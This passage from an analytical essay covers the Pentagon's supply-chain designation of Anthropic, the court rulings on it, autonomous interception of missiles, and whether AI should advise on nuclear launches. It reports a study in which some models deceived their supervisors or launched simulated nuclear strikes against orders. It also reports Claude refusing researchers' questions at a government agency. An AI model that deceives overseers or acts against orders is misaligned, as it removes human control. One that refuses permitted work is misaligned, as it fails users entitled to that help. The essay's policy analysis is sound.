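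Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation under the first law and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

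The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California judge read the first law as requiring a bad motive and found none. Two of the three appeals judges read the second law as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

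In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no broad legal question to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Brief searches found no decision by early December.

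The exclusion therefore remained in force. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted article. Other suppliers had replaced Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service analysis by Harris and Cho, reports that the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems.

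Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications". If so, an aid inside C2BMC, whose full name includes "battle management", would need the missile-defence exception. As Anthropic describes its two restrictions, they would allow the parallel proposal even without that exception, because the AI's output alone would not launch anything.

### Is autonomous interception in space low-risk?

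Michael argues more broadly that the military should be free to automate interception. In SecurityWeek he says that a human operator might not be able to tell targets apart by eye, and that an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space and aim only at "something that's trying to get you".

Part of this argument is persuasive. An interceptor that hits a warhead in space is far less likely to kill a bystander than a drone choosing targets in a town. Failing to fire could also lead to the destruction of a city, so it makes sense to accept some mistaken shots.

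But his two reasons apply to different missiles. A hypersonic glide weapon leaves little time, but after its rocket burns out it flies mostly within the atmosphere. An ICBM's warhead travels through space, but the crew in the example still has about 17 minutes when the AI's proposal appears, so it can take a minute to ask a radar site whether the track is real. Both reasons apply best to orbital interceptors that hit a missile while its engine is burning, which Golden Dome's planners want but have not yet demonstrated.

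By saying "something that's trying to get you", he also assumes that somebody has identified the target correctly. In 1995 Russian radar crews could not at first tell a research rocket from an American missile. An orbital interceptor would have to distinguish a satellite launch from an attack in the first few minutes, when the two look most alike, and a mistake could destroy another country's rocket, possibly with a crew aboard. With GMD, the more likely mistake is to hit a decoy, which harms nobody in space but leaves the warhead on course for Los Angeles.

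Mistaken shots also use up interceptors. One mistaken salvo of four, at about $280 million, might be tolerable, but an enemy who learned what triggered the software could make it fire repeatedly. A crew might notice the pattern after the first salvo. Russia could also misread the interceptors as an attack, wherever the collision took place.

### What a supplier can control in half an hour

A supplier can do almost nothing to enforce its contract between minute 7 and minute 24. If the Pentagon used a model against its terms, the supplier could complain or sue afterwards, but no court would act within those 17 minutes. The supplier has influence mainly beforehand, when it negotiates the terms and trains the model, and afterwards, when it decides whether to renew the contract or update the model.

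Anthropic might have no way to intervene. Albergotti reports that the military accessed Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's platform. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that during the court case the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court still found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

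Training matters because a model can refuse a request on its own. Steptoe recounts evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It also describes the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited. A rival's model might also refuse, even if its maker had agreed to all lawful uses, because a contract doesn't change how a model responds.

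In the example, a refusal would do limited damage. The language model only explains the plan, so the optimiser's shots could still appear on the screen without an explanation, and the crew would continue with its procedure. A refusal would be more dangerous if crews relied on the aid, or if the system showed no plan until the language model had responded.

Military control would therefore require several things from a supplier, whatever its terms of use:

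- a fixed version of the model that runs without a connection to the supplier
- no updates until the military has accepted and retested them
- a written account of what the supplier trained the model to refuse
- permission for missile-defence use, agreed before any launch

Testers could then look for refusals in advance. They would need thousands of varied trials to show that refusals were rare, and would have to repeat them after an update. A second supplier would help if the first withdrew, but the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that large organisations replace such components slowly.

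These measures would give the military authority over the software, but that is only one of the four conditions for a crew's control. John Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI targeting project Maven, sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute. O'Brien reports that he called its restrictions "reasonable" and said language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". If he is right, a contract that permits every lawful use would allow the Pentagon to rely on language models before they are ready.

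Albergotti also cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to bargaining between a defence secretary and a company's chief executive. Congress could do so fairly easily for interception by stating which steps a person must approve, which Section 1638 does not do.

### A ban on AI advice about nuclear launch

A stricter proposal would forbid AI from advising on nuclear launches as well as from carrying them out. The reasoning resembles that of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who point out that an advisory system can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out, and that its performance may drift without its operators noticing. If advice can decide the outcome, a pledge that covers only the final order leaves much of the danger unaddressed.

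Research on language models gives some support for this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 models in simulated settings. Some models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old, and the study tested agents that could act rather than systems that only give advice.

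One reply is that nobody could verify an international ban. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the missiles limited by a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether a language model wrote a general's briefing. For now, Fujimoto and Benz see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which rival states tell each other what they are doing without agreeing to limits.

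This objection is a good one against a treaty but is weak against a national rule, because the United States would not need Russia's permission to keep AI-written nuclear options out of its president's briefings and could check its own software and records.

Deciding what counts as advice is harder. Early-warning software that merges sensor data influences a launch decision, and Congress has welcomed AI in early warning because it might prevent a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz also note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its command networks included connecting NC3 to them. Closer connections make it harder to separate advice on interception from advice on retaliation.

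A ban could work if it were narrow. It might forbid AI to propose, rank or recommend nuclear options but allow it to process sensor data and plan interceptions. The parallel proposal would then remain legal. Its estimate of the chance of interception could still reach the president's call, so the ban would also need a disclosure rule.
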